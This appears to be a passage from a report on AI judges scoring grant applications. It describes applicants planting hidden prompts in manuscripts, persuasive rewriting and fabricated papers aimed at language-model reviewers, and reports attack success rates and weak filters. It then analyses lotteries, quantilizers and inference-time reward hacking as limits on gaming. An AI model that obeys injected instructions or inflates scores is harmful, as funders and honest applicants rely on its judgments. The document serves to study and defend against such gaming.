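Presenting work that is wrong or never happened is a more serious kind of gaming than rewriting a description of real work. In Wang and colleagues' BadScientist experiment, language models gave favourable reviews to AI-written papers with no real experiments behind them. In another test, an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI agents, and more than half of those 10 contained fabricated or unsupported claims.

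The most direct evidence comes from Dycke and Gurevych (2026), summarised in the same survey. They made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 versions, the change broke a link between the evidence and a central claim, while the other 540 had harmless changes for comparison. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. This fits the earlier finding that a small model's reviews missed most of the flaws planted in grant proposals.

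Better models can find real faults when asked to criticise. In a study of 82 papers from *Nature* journals, 45 scientists rated criticisms made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and by human reviewers. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human review, though GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. A model that finds faults may still give them too little weight in the score. In about 16% of the rounds that raised a paper's score in the rewriting tests by Yang and colleagues, the AI reviewer's criticisms became harsher, but new praise outweighed them.

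If AI judges prefer machine-written text, applicants could gain by having a model write their proposals. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour text they generated themselves. The evidence from reviewing is weaker. In the experiment on abstracts, rewording by a model succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones, and Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be closer to what the reviewer prefers. Greater fluency doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the most successful style made the abstracts slightly less predictable to a separate language model.

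A preference for machine-written text would work differently from the other kinds of gaming. If every applicant used a model to write, nobody would gain an advantage. Otherwise, people who write their own proposals would lose places in the ranking to applicants who used a model and may not have meant to game anything.

### What a filter could catch

Hidden instructions are the easiest manipulation to defend against, because an honest application has no reason to contain them. Software can compare the text visible on the page with the text stored in the file and flag any difference. A funder can also give the judge an image of each page, which shows only what a person would see. Keuper tested five ways of reading a document, and the two that appeared to work from images left out the hidden text.

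Filters that look for suspicious content are less reliable. Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight defences on machine translations. A second language model that screened each submission cut the success rate of attacks from about 60% to 27%, but it also blocked a third of the clean submissions. At that rate, la Caixa's screen would have wrongly blocked about 240 of its 714 applicants in 2025 if all were honest. The defence that stopped the most attacks changed how the software split up the text before the judge read it. It cut the success rate to 17% but preserved less than a third of the judge's normal scoring. Adding warnings to the judge's instructions did little harm but gave no measurable protection.

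These figures come from short texts, and a stronger model would probably screen better. But a determined applicant can adapt to a filter. Wang and colleagues report that one detection method caught many hidden instructions until the attacker was allowed to adapt to it.

Detecting false content requires evidence from outside the text. In one experiment, giving auditors a project's code, logs and records of what the programs had done raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. A funder could ask for the same records for any preliminary results, but most of a grant proposal describes work that hasn't started, and logs can't show whether the plans are realistic.

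A persuasive rewrite contains nothing definite for a filter to detect. The text is visible, the facts are unchanged, and Yang and colleagues point out that such revisions break no current conference policy. Detecting machine-written text is a poor substitute. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026 ran a detector on 969 position papers. It gave 28% the maximum AI score when run on whole documents, but only 13% were high-confidence cases when it was run on 100-word passages. Even a perfect detector would mostly find people who had used AI for permitted help with their writing.

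### How often people have tried

Some authors have hidden instructions for AI reviewers in real submissions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, two asked for both, and three gave the AI a detailed outline of the review to write. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts, reports that the organisers of ICML 2025 found similar instructions in papers they had originally accepted. The tool's developers also found hidden prompts in doctoral theses, coursework and many CVs, almost all of which told the model to recommend hiring the candidate.

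Eighteen is very few for a server that receives thousands of papers every month. It is also a minimum, because an audit finds only the kinds of instruction it can detect. Outsiders cannot run the same search on grant applications, so only funders can count the attempts in them.

Past attempts may be a poor guide to what applicants would do once AI scoring is official. In 2025, authors could only guess that a reviewer might paste their paper into a chatbot, and some commentators defended hidden instructions as protection against reviewers who did. CRANE's applicants had read in the call document that AI might assess their proposals, and money depended on the result. But the penalties are clearer now that ICLR treats hidden instructions to AI as research misconduct, which should discourage authors with a reputation to lose.

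Nobody can count rewriting in the same way, because a rewritten document looks normal. Wang and colleagues also conclude that there is little evidence so far of any kind of manipulation changing conferences' official decisions. The experiments show what an applicant could do to an AI judge, and the audits show that some people want to do it, but neither shows what share of applications a funder should expect to be gamed.

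### Nudges and maximum scores

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which doesn't show how much the score rose. Li, Xu and colleagues count an attack as a success if it raises the score at all, after allowing for any real change in the quality of the text. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 83%, but the average rise was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little over one point out of ten. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, the success rate was 92% and the average rise was 0.26. One of the attacks raised that model's scores by an average of 0.86, close to the maximum possible rise of 0.9, which is from 1 to 10 out of ten.

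A nudge adds a limited amount to the score an application would otherwise get. Most of the rewriting results are nudges, with gains of around one point out of ten. Merit still counts, because a good proposal outscores a bad one when both get the same nudge. The gains from rewriting also seem to have a limit. In tests by Yang and colleagues, papers with serious gaps in their experiments stopped improving at scores of about 5.0 to 5.5, however much the system revised them.

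Maximum-score manipulation raises an application to the top of the scale regardless of its merit. A successful injection on a vulnerable model comes close to this. The hidden instruction raised most of the Gemini models' low-scoring papers to 8 or more, and the most effective attack on Mistral Small added an average of 14 points out of 35. When maximum-score manipulation works, the funder can learn nothing about the proposal from its score, and an empty application can rank alongside an excellent one.

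Keuper counted a borderline accept as an acceptance, so the 100% acceptance rates do not show that the papers received the maximum score. The difference between being accepted and scoring the maximum matters most to a funder that awards grants outright to the highest-scoring applications.

How far a gain in score moves an application up the ranking depends on how spread out the honest scores are. When an AI judge gives almost everyone similar marks, even a modest gain can help an applicant nearly as much as a maximum score. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation moves an average application above 84% of the others, and a gain of two moves it above 98%. In one of the UKRI calls, Gemma's scores were so close together that a gain of 0.6 points would have put an average proposal near the very top, though nobody has measured how much rewriting those proposals would change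 their scores.

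## How much does a draw reduce what a manipulated score can win?

An applicant has a financial reason to game an AI judge when

gain in selection probability × value of the award > cost of gaming

A draw reduces only the gain from gaming a score, which is the chance of funding with the gamed score minus the chance with an honest one. It doesn't reduce the time and money that gaming takes, or the risk of getting caught. A funder can make getting caught worse for the applicant by adding penalties.

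Suppose a funder has 100 applications and ten awards of £50,000, the size of the largest award in CRANE's call. Under strict ranking, the ten highest-scoring applications win, so gaming that pushes a weak application to the top raises its chance of selection from 0 to 1 and is worth £50,000 to the applicant. If the funder instead draws the ten winners at random from the 40 highest-scoring applications, the same gaming raises the chance from 0 to 0.25 and is worth £12,500 on average. Gaming is still worthwhile on average if it costs the applicant less than that.

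The draw would therefore deter an applicant whose gaming would cost £20,000, perhaps because it meant fabricating months of preliminary results, but not one who used a cheaper method. Rewording an abstract took Li, Zhang and colleagues about five minutes and cost $1. To make even £100 of effort unprofitable, the funder would have to keep the gain in the chance of winning below 0.002. But with ten awards for 100 applications, everyone in the pool has a chance of at least 0.1, so an outsider who gets in always has an expected gain of at least £5,000. Only a draw among all 100 applications would remove the incentive, and that would make the scores useless.

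A draw removes the reason to cheat for some applicants. Under strict ranking, an application that would rank 11th to 40th without cheating wins an award if cheating lifts it into the top ten. In the draw, it already has the same 0.25 chance as everyone else in the pool. But applicants can't be sure of their rank. Someone who thinks an honest application has a 60% chance of reaching the pool can still raise their chance of an award by 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, by cheating to guarantee a place in it.

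A draw also lowers the score a cheat needs, which puts it within reach of weaker applications. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% starts 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the top 40% only 0.25 above it. Suppose gaming adds half a standard deviation to a score. Under strict ranking, about 12 of the 100 applicants could use this to reach the top 10%, and each would gain a whole award. In the draw, about 20 could use it to reach the top 40%, but each would gain only a one-in-four chance of an award. If each acted alone, their gains would add up to about 12 awards under strict ranking and five in the draw.

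### Thirty cheats instead of one

A single cheat can take at most one award. If 30 applicants whose proposals don't belong in the top 40 all push their scores to the top, they can take all ten awards under strict ranking. In a draw from a pool that always consists of the 40 highest scores, they fill 30 places and win 7.5 awards on average. Gaming has pushed 30 honest applications out of the pool, and the ten that remain win the other 2.5 awards on average.

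A fixed quality threshold limits the damage better. If the 40 best applications clear the threshold honestly and the 30 gamed ones also clear it, the pool grows to 70. The gamed applications then win 30/70 of the 10 awards, or 4.3 on average. No honest applicant loses a place in the draw, but each one's chance of an award falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

With a threshold, gaming also becomes less rewarding as it spreads. The first cheat brings the pool to 41 and gains about £12,200 on average, while the thirtieth brings it to 70 and gains about £7,100. If the pool is instead fixed at 40, the average gain stays at £12,500 until cheats fill every place.

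This only works if the funder sets the threshold before seeing the scores and keeps to it. If the funder raises the threshold afterwards to keep the pool manageable, the pool is effectively fixed in size again, and gamed applications push out honest ones.

### A limit on the gamed share of awards

Both kinds of draw obey a simple limit. Let *n* be the number of applications and *k* the number of awards. The pool fraction, *q*, is the share of all applications that enter the pool, and the gamed share, *f*, is the share of all applications that are gamed. The pool then holds *qn* applications, each with a chance of *k/(qn)*, and at most *fn* of them are gamed. The expected number of gamed winners is therefore at most

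*fn* × *k/(qn)* = (*f/q*) × *k*

On average, gamed applications win at most *f/q* of the awards. In the example, *f* is 0.3, so the limit is 75% when the pool is the top 40 and 43% when it is the top 70. The table gives the limit for other cases, again assuming that one application in ten is funded.

| Gamed share of applications | Strict ranking | Draw from top 20% | Draw from top 40% | Draw from top 70% |
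|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |

The limit doesn't depend on how applicants fool the judge or how far their scores rise, so it holds even against an attack the funder has never heard of. But the limit is only an average, and a single draw can exceed it. If five gamed applications enter a pool of 40, they win an average of 1.25 of the ten awards, and there is a 78% chance that at least one of them wins.

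A funder who expected 5% of applications to be gamed, and could accept losing a fifth of the awards to them, would have to draw from at least the top 25%. But nobody has a good estimate of *f*, and applicants can raise it by submitting more applications.

The same limit appears in research on safer AI systems. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most ten times that from picking from the base distribution itself.

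Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*, so the expected hidden harm can't grow by more than that factor, whatever the harms are. For a funder, the base distribution is a draw among all applications, and the hidden harm is 1 for a gamed application and 0 for an honest one. If a draw among all applications would give gamed ones a share *f* of the awards, a draw from the top *q* gives them at most *f/q*.

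Taylor also showed that quantilizers are the best of the strategies that keep costs low in this sense. In funding terms, a rule that keeps to the *f/q* limit against every possible attack can't give any application a chance above *k/(qn)*. Giving the top-scoring applications that full chance until the awards run out produces the highest average score under the cap, and this is the same as an ordinary draw from the top *q*.

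MIRI warns that the result depends strongly on the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a base distribution. People who specify a goal may forget to rule out some failures, but they shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. A funder can't rely on this, because its base distribution is whatever people choose to submit.

MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and grants are awarded in repeated rounds. An applicant with a reusable trick and a 0.25 chance in each round has a 68% chance of winning at least once in four rounds, although under strict ranking the same trick could win all four. The guarantee also weakens if the harm comes from a combination of results. For a funder mainly worried about gamed applications winning two rounds in a row, drawing from the top 40% could make that 6.25 times as likely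 as drawing from everyone, because the factor of 1/*q* (here 2.5) applies twice.

### Tests of softer selection

Always taking the top score is risky even when nobody cheats. Developers often have a language model write several answers and use a second model to pick the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the more answers there are, the more likely it is that the second model has overrated the winner. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. As selection gets stricter, the winner's true quality can rise at first and then fall.

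Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is to pick an answer at random, with odds that favour high scores. Each answer's chance is proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its score. When λ is zero, every answer has the same chance, and when λ is very large, the top score almost always wins. They report that a well-chosen λ did better than always taking the top score.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried the same remedy on a simulated robot arm. A control model repeatedly proposed 75 candidate movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. When the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, the arm completed the task safely in 48.7% of runs if the top-scoring movement was chosen, and in 53.0% if the movement was drawn at random with a moderate preference for higher scores. When the simulator made the arm respond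 too strongly, the draw raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noise in the positions of objects, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Drawing almost uniformly lost most of the benefit of scoring.

Each of these figures comes from 600 runs, so chance could explain much of a four-point improvement. The simulator's errors were also accidental, whereas a cheat looks for errors to exploit. The results only weakly support drawing lots among high scorers when the very highest scores are the least trustworthy.

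Goldberg and colleagues proved that some fixed choice of winners is always at least as good as a draw. Their proof assumes the funder knows how likely each error is, so it doesn't contradict these results. A funder who knew that most top scores were gamed could reject them, but once applicants learned of the rule, they would aim for slightly lower scores.

### Limiting what a small gain can win

The *f/q* limit does not depend on how much a score rises. An application just outside the top 40 gains 0.25 whether its author raises its score by a hundredth of a point or all the way to a perfect score. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) illustrates the problem with eight candidates and two awards. One candidate wins outright, and two others enter a draw for the remaining award. If one reviewer gives a fourth candidate one more point, that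 candidate joins the draw. Its chance rises from 0 to 1/3, and the chance of each of the other two falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Goldberg and colleagues want selection probabilities to change gradually with the scores, a property they call smoothness. With all review scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule is *L*-smooth if

total change in selection probabilities ≤ *L* × total change in review scores

They propose a rule with this property, the Clipped Linear Lottery, which works as follows:

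1. Give each application a quality estimate, such as its mean review score.
2. Multiply every estimate by the same slope, *w*.
3. Add the same number, *b*, to every result.
4. Replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. Choose *b* so that the final values add up to the number of awards.
5. Use these values as selection probabilities and draw the winners.

With *r* reviews per application, a slope of *Lr*/2 makes the lottery *L*-smooth. In the paper's worked example, four candidates compete for two awards, the slope is 2 and *b* is −0.6. The two middle candidates have estimates of 0.4 and 0.7, so their chances are 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8. The same formula gives 0 or less for the weakest candidate, who has no chance, and 1 or more for the strongest, who is certain to win. The four probabilities add up to two, the number of awards.

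An applicant who raises their mean score by *d* gains at most *w* × *d* in selection probability. If *b* stayed the same, the probabilities would then add up to more than the number of awards, so *b* has to fall, which reduces the gain. Suppose the strongest candidate in the example has an estimate of 0.9, and the candidate on 0.4 raises theirs to 0.5. Then *b* falls to −0.7, and the chance of the candidate who moved up to 0.5 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, rather than to the 0.4 it would reach if *b* stayed the same. The chance of the candidate on 0.7 falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

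This helps against an AI judge that gives almost everyone similar marks, because the gain is at most *wd* no matter how many rivals the application passes.

The drawback is that weaker applications sometimes win. Goldberg and colleagues measure the loss as the winners' total score under strict ranking minus the winners' expected total under the lottery, and prove that it is at most *k*(1 − *k/n*)/(4*w*) for *k* awards and *n* applications. With ten awards for 100 applications, the limit is 0.225/*w* per award. The loss reaches that limit when ten equally good applications score 0.5/*w* higher than 90 equally weak ones. Each of the ten then has a 0.55 chance of winning and each of the 90 has a 0.05 chance, so the weaker applications win 4.5 of the ten awards on average.

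The table applies this to a score increase of 0.1, or one point out of ten, slightly less than the average gain from rewriting in Yang and colleagues' tests. The lottery band is the range of scores that give an application a chance of an award but not a guarantee.

| Slope (*w*) | Width of lottery band | Most the nudge can gain | Value of that gain | Worst-case loss of score per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
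| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | £5,000 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | £10,000 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | £25,000 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | £50,000 | 0.023 |

Halving the slope halves the most a nudge can gain and doubles the worst-case loss. No equally smooth rule can do much better, because Goldberg and colleagues prove that, for the slopes in the table, its worst-case loss is at least 1 − *k/n* times this rule's, which is 90% here. The exponential rule from the robot tests is also smooth, but it lost more quality at every level of smoothness they tried, and it gives even the weakest application some chance of winning.

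The formula also equates scores with merit. If gaming has inflated some of the scores, or the judge is as inaccurate as Gemma was on the UKRI applications, giving up some score reduces real quality by less than the table indicates.

Smoothness protects less against an AI judge than against a panel. If an applicant wins over one of five human reviewers, the mean score rises by only a fifth of that reviewer's increase. If all five reviews come from the same model, one rewrite can raise every score, and therefore the mean, by the full amount. Bunched scores cause another problem. If honest scores occupy only a tenth of the scale, a slope of 2 makes applicants' chances of winning differ by at most 0.2. A funder who wants the scores to matter more must steepen the slope, and at a slope of 10, raising a score by 0.1 can raise the chance of winning from 0 to 1.

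### Maximum scores and automatic awards

The *wd* limit gives no useful bound on an attack that produces a maximum score. At a slope of 2, the limit reaches 1 once the score rises by 0.5, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway. In the example, the average rises that Li, Xu and colleagues measured, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for GPT-OSS-120B, would be worth at most £12,000 and £26,000. But the attack that added 0.86 would make almost any application certain to win.

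A very flat slope would ensure that no application was certain to win, but it would also give many awards to weak applications. At a slope of 0.25, if ten perfect applications competed with 90 worthless ones for ten awards, each perfect application would have only a 0.325 chance of winning, and the worthless ones would win 6.75 awards on average.

Partial lotteries are most vulnerable to gaming when they guarantee awards to high scorers. The Clipped Linear Lottery guarantees an award to any application that scores far enough above the others, and so does any rule that funds the top group outright and draws lots among the middle. Suppose the funder gives awards to the five highest-scoring applications and draws the other five winners from the next 35. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming that every gamed application gets a maximum score and would have won nothing without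 gaming.

| Rule | Awards won by 5 gamed applications | Awards won by 30 gamed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 5 | 10 |
| Top five funded, five drawn from next 35 | 5 | 8.6 |
| Ten drawn from top 40 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Ten drawn from all above a fixed threshold | 1.1 | 4.3 |

Against five cheats, the rule with automatic awards does no better than strict ranking. In general, if no application's chance of winning exceeds *c*, gamed applications win at most *fnc/k* of the awards. Automatic awards make *c* equal to 1, which gives the same limit as strict ranking.

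Nudges threaten the automatic awards less, because a weak application that gains one point out of ten will rarely reach the very top. A funder could therefore keep the automatic awards if people closely read the few applications due to receive them before confirming the awards.

Another option is to change the fourth step of the Clipped Linear Lottery to cap each probability at, say, 0.25. A nudge could then gain at most *wd*, and a maximum score could gain at most 0.25. With ten awards for 100 applications, gamed applications would win a share of the awards at most 2.5 times their share of the field, just as in a draw from the top 40%. But the best honest application would also have at most a 0.25 chance of an award.

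### The Swiss rule and MERIT

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has had the option of drawing lots since 2021, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. It draws only among proposals whose range of estimated ranks includes the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the statistical model behind these ranges. The model treats each score as a combination of the proposal's quality, the assessor's usual strictness or generosity, and random error. It then estimates each proposal's rank, with a range that has a 50% probability of containing the true rank.

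Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure a political choice. A higher figure would widen the ranges and put more proposals in the draw. They wanted to keep draws small because lotteries were controversial. When they applied the method to a fellowship round from February 2020, three of the five panels needed no draw, and the other two each had to draw two winners from four proposals. Of the 32 fellowships available for the proposals panels had discussed, 28 would have been awarded without a draw.

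The draw is just as small in the Foundation's main grant scheme. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) applied the Swiss rule to 353 real proposals. The rule funded 28.0% outright and put 3.7% into a draw, each with a 0.54 chance of funding. About 99 of the 106 awards were therefore automatic, so an applicant who could obtain a maximum score would almost certainly win outright.

An AI judge could make matters worse. The ranges depend on how much assessors disagree, but repeated readings by a gamed AI judge may all be too high. The Swiss model can correct for a judge that is generous to everyone, but if every reading of one application is too high, the excess raises the model's estimate of that proposal's quality. Taking more readings then narrows the range and makes the gamed application look even more certain to deserve funding. Heyard and colleagues cite an older warning that no statistical technique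 can make up for data that lack integrity.

MERIT, which Goldberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, also starts from a range for each proposal. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be the better one. MERIT finds the selection probabilities that would fund the most of the true top *k* proposals, on average, if the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow were correct. It then adjusts the probabilities so that a proposal can't win if another with an entirely higher range loses. Proposals in the draw can have different chances of winning, which were between 0.16 and 0.83 on one set of conference reviews.

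The method is equivalent to a game against an opponent who chooses the true ranking to hurt the funder. That opponent has to stay within the ranges, whereas someone who manipulates an AI judge changes them, so the equivalence doesn't show that the method defends against gaming. MERIT also keeps the automatic awards. On the Swiss data, it funded 28.3% of proposals outright and drew lots among 3.4%.

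Both methods can turn a small change in a score into a large change in someone's chances. In one constructed example with ten proposals and three awards, an arbitrarily small change to one proposal switches the Swiss rule from funding the top three outright to drawing among all ten. MERIT can never switch between those extremes, but it isn't smooth either. For their 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues searched real review data for the one-point change in a single review that altered the selection probabilities most. With enough awards for 10% of applications, the largest effects on any one application's chance were as follows:

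| Review data | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Swiss grants, 2020 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

These are the worst cases in each dataset, and the researchers calculated the ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time instead of using the Swiss model. An applicant would also struggle to aim for such a jump, because an application's position depends on everyone else's scores. But ordinary rewriting can produce a one-point rise, and with an AI judge that rise could apply to every reading instead of only one.

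A funder can combine ranges with smoothness by making the ranges wide enough. If each range extends at least 1/(2*w*) above and below the estimate, the Clipped Linear Lottery never funds a proposal ahead of one whose range is entirely above its own. At a slope of 2, the funder then treats any two proposals with estimates within 0.5 of each other as possibly equal.

For an AI judge, a funder could base the ranges on how much gaming can raise a score, as well as on how much the readings disagree. If rewriting an application can add 0.12 to its score, each range should extend at least 0.12 below the score. If a hidden instruction can raise any application to the maximum score, each range should extend to the bottom of the scale. All the ranges would then overlap, and MERIT would draw lots among all the applications.

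## Do applicants put in less effort when winners are drawn by lot?

Applicants choose how hard to work on a proposal, although the arithmetic so far has treated their effort as fixed. A high score is worth less to them when it earns only a place in a draw. Economists study such choices with contest models, in which people spend time or money competing for prizes. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) applies one of these models to research grants.

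A funder has little use for proposals beyond finding good projects, whereas a company that runs a design competition can use the designs. Much of the work that goes into proposals is lost to science. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals.

### A model of how much work goes into a proposal

In the model, each researcher has a project of scientific value *v*, which the funder can't observe. The researcher decides how strong a proposal to write, and the funder ranks the proposals by strength. Writing costs the researcher the science they could have done in the same time, although they recover a share of that cost, *k*, because writing sharpens the idea. Each researcher chooses the strength that maximises

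(*v* + *v*₀) × chance of funding − (1 − *k*) × cost of writing

Here *v*₀ is the private benefit of winning a grant, such as promotion or prestige. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, *v*₀ is zero, *k* is one third, and preparing a proposal of strength *x* takes *x*²/*v* in effort. Project values run from 0.25 to 1, and low values are the most common. Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

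Dividing by *v* means that a strong proposal takes less effort to write about a good idea than about a poor one. Gross and Bergstrom say this is why proposals reveal which ideas are good, though AI writing tools may make proposals less revealing. Good ideas have a second advantage in the model, because a grant is worth more to a researcher with a better project.

Suppose the panel judges strength perfectly and funds the top 15% of researchers outright. The share of projects worth more than *v* is (16/9)(1 − *v*)², so the best 15% are those worth more than 0.71. A researcher whose project is worth just under 0.71 would gain almost that much by winning a grant. To keep such researchers out, the winners must write proposals so strong that matching them would take 0.71 in unrecovered work. The weakest winner therefore puts in about 0.71 in unrecovered work for a grant worth 0.71, and ends up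 no better off.

Suppose the funder makes the same number of awards by drawing lots among the top 45%. The cut-off falls to a project worth 0.50, and each researcher in the pool has a one in three chance of a grant. A place in the pool is therefore worth 0.50/3, or about 0.17, to a researcher at the cut-off, who will do no more than that amount of unrecovered work to get in. The table compares the two rules for 100 researchers, using Gross and Bergstrom's formulas.

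| | 15 funded outright | 15 drawn from the top 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who apply | 15 | 45 |
| Strength of each proposal | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Unrecovered cost to the weakest applicant | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Average unrecovered cost per applicant | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Unrecovered cost per award | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Average value of a funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Value minus cost, per award | 0.18 | 0.28 |

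The average applicant's effort falls by 80%, but three times as many people apply, so total effort falls by only 39%. The draw funds less valuable projects, but in this example the effort saved is greater than the value lost. Researchers with the best projects still do worse. Someone with a project worth 0.9 puts effort worth 0.09 instead of 0.56 into the proposal, but their expected gain after subtracting effort falls from 0.34 to 0.21 because they now win only a third of the time.

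Gross and Bergstrom prove that the value per award and the effort applicants put in per award depend on the share of researchers admitted to the draw, not on the number of awards. If the funder halves the number of awards but admits the same share, a place in the pool is worth half as much and applicants put in half as much effort to get one. Without a draw, the effort per award rises as the funder cuts the number of awards.

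Private rewards increase the waste. If winning a grant brings a career benefit of 0.25 on top of the science, the unrecovered cost per award under outright funding rises to 0.85, more than the average funded project's value of 0.81. Science would then be better off if the funder gave the money to researchers picked at random. With the draw, the cost rises to 0.58, still less than the average value of 0.66.

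A perfect panel is unrealistic, so Gross and Bergstrom also modelled one that recognises weak proposals easily but struggles to separate strong ones. Their main conclusions held. Panel errors even reduced waste when awards were scarce, because polishing a strong proposal barely improved its chances. They also modelled a three-tier draw that gave better proposals better odds. Its benefits and drawbacks fell between those of a contest and a simple draw.

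Researchers writing in 2019 knew of no study that compared applicants' effort under lotteries and conventional grant competitions, but they pointed to two reforms that had failed to save applicants' time. In 2012, two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation moved to a two-stage process, and the total workload barely fell. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application, and applicants spent more time on it than before. Both cases fit a model in which the size and number of awards determine how hard people work, regardless of the application process, but neither reform involved a lottery.

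### How luck changes the return to effort

Luck in the scoring also affects how much an extra day's work is worth. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed this for people competing at work. In their simplest case, two equally able workers each produce an output that is the sum of their investment in skill and luck, and the higher output wins the larger prize. Each worker invests up to the point where

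gap between the prizes × density of near ties = cost of a little more investment

*Robust Tournaments* (2025) explains that incentives come from near ties, because a little more effort changes the result only when the contest is close. The density of near ties measures how likely luck is to leave two contestants almost level. If luck follows a bell curve, doubling its spread halves this density and so halves the return to effort. Lazear and Rosen show that an employer can make up for this by widening the gap between the prizes. A funder that introduced a draw could similarly undo some of the draw's effect by making fewer, larger grants.

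Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, extended the analysis to any number of contestants and prizes. When there are many equal contestants, the return to effort is the value of the prize multiplied by the density of luck at the cut-off for winning. A partial lottery changes this in two ways, since it makes a place above the cut-off worth less but also moves the cut-off:

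return to effort = value of award × chance in the draw × density of luck at the cut-off

The table applies this formula to ten awards for 100 equally able applicants, with luck that follows a bell curve.

| Rule | Chance once in the pool | Density at the cut-off | Return to effort, relative to strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 1 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Draw from top 20% | 0.5 | 0.28 | 80% |
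| Draw from top 40% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 55% |
| Draw from top 70% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 28% |
| Draw from everyone | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

Drawing winners from the top 40% of applicants, instead of funding the top 10% outright, reduces the value of a place above the cut-off by 75% but reduces the return to a little extra work by only 45%. More applicants score close to the top 40% line than the top 10% line, so a slightly better proposal is more likely to move an applicant across it. For the same reason, a funder could increase effort by making more awards without a draw. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that, when luck is symmetric and small errors are the most common, effort is greatest if half the contestants win.

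The effect on effort also depends on how luck is distributed. If luck follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, the two changes in the formula cancel exactly, and a wider pool doesn't reduce effort. With a still heavier tail, a wider pool would increase effort. Nobody has measured which distribution best describes grant scores, so the 45% is only an illustration.

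Drugov and Ryvkin show that even the variance of luck does not reliably predict effort. They compare a distribution in which most errors are small with one in which most are large. The second has three times the variance, yet it produces more effort in a winner-take-all contest with four or more players. More luck is certain to reduce effort, whatever the prizes and the number of players, only if it moves no pair of points in the distribution closer together and moves some pairs further apart.

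These results assume equally able contestants. When one contestant is far ahead, neither has much reason to try, and more luck can give both a reason. Suppose the stronger of two contestants has an advantage equal to twice the standard deviation of the difference in their luck. By Drugov and Ryvkin's formula, doubling the spread of the luck then multiplies the return to effort by about 2.2, although it would halve the return between equals. A draw could have a similar effect on researchers who would have had no hope under strict ranking. Some would work harder on their proposals, and others might start to think gaming was worthwhile.

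Very accurate ranking can also discourage people. Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2022) show in *The limits of meritocracy* that it reduces output when contestants are similar enough, and Drugov and Ryvkin explain that some contestants drop out when luck plays too small a part in the result. Reviewers disagree so much that grant review has probably not reached that point. An AI judge could bring it closer if applicants can run the same model themselves and learn their scores before they submit. They would then know whether another revision was likely to be worth the effort, which a human panel never tells them before the deadline.

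### What Explorer Grant applicants reported

The most direct evidence on effort comes from Liu and colleagues' survey of people who had applied for New Zealand's Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019. Of the 325 people invited, 126 replied. When asked whether knowing about the lottery had affected the time they spent on the application, 75% said it had made no difference, 16% said they had spent less time, 5% said they had spent more, and the rest were unsure. The median applicant estimated that the six-page form had taken ten days.

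Of the applicants who replied, 69% also said the lottery had not affected how they approached writing their proposals, and 25% said it had. One who had changed approach concentrated on showing that the project met the scheme's definition of transformative research, knowing that the panel would not rank the proposals. That is a sensible response to a threshold, and an applicant facing an AI judge could likewise find out what earns a pass and work only on that.

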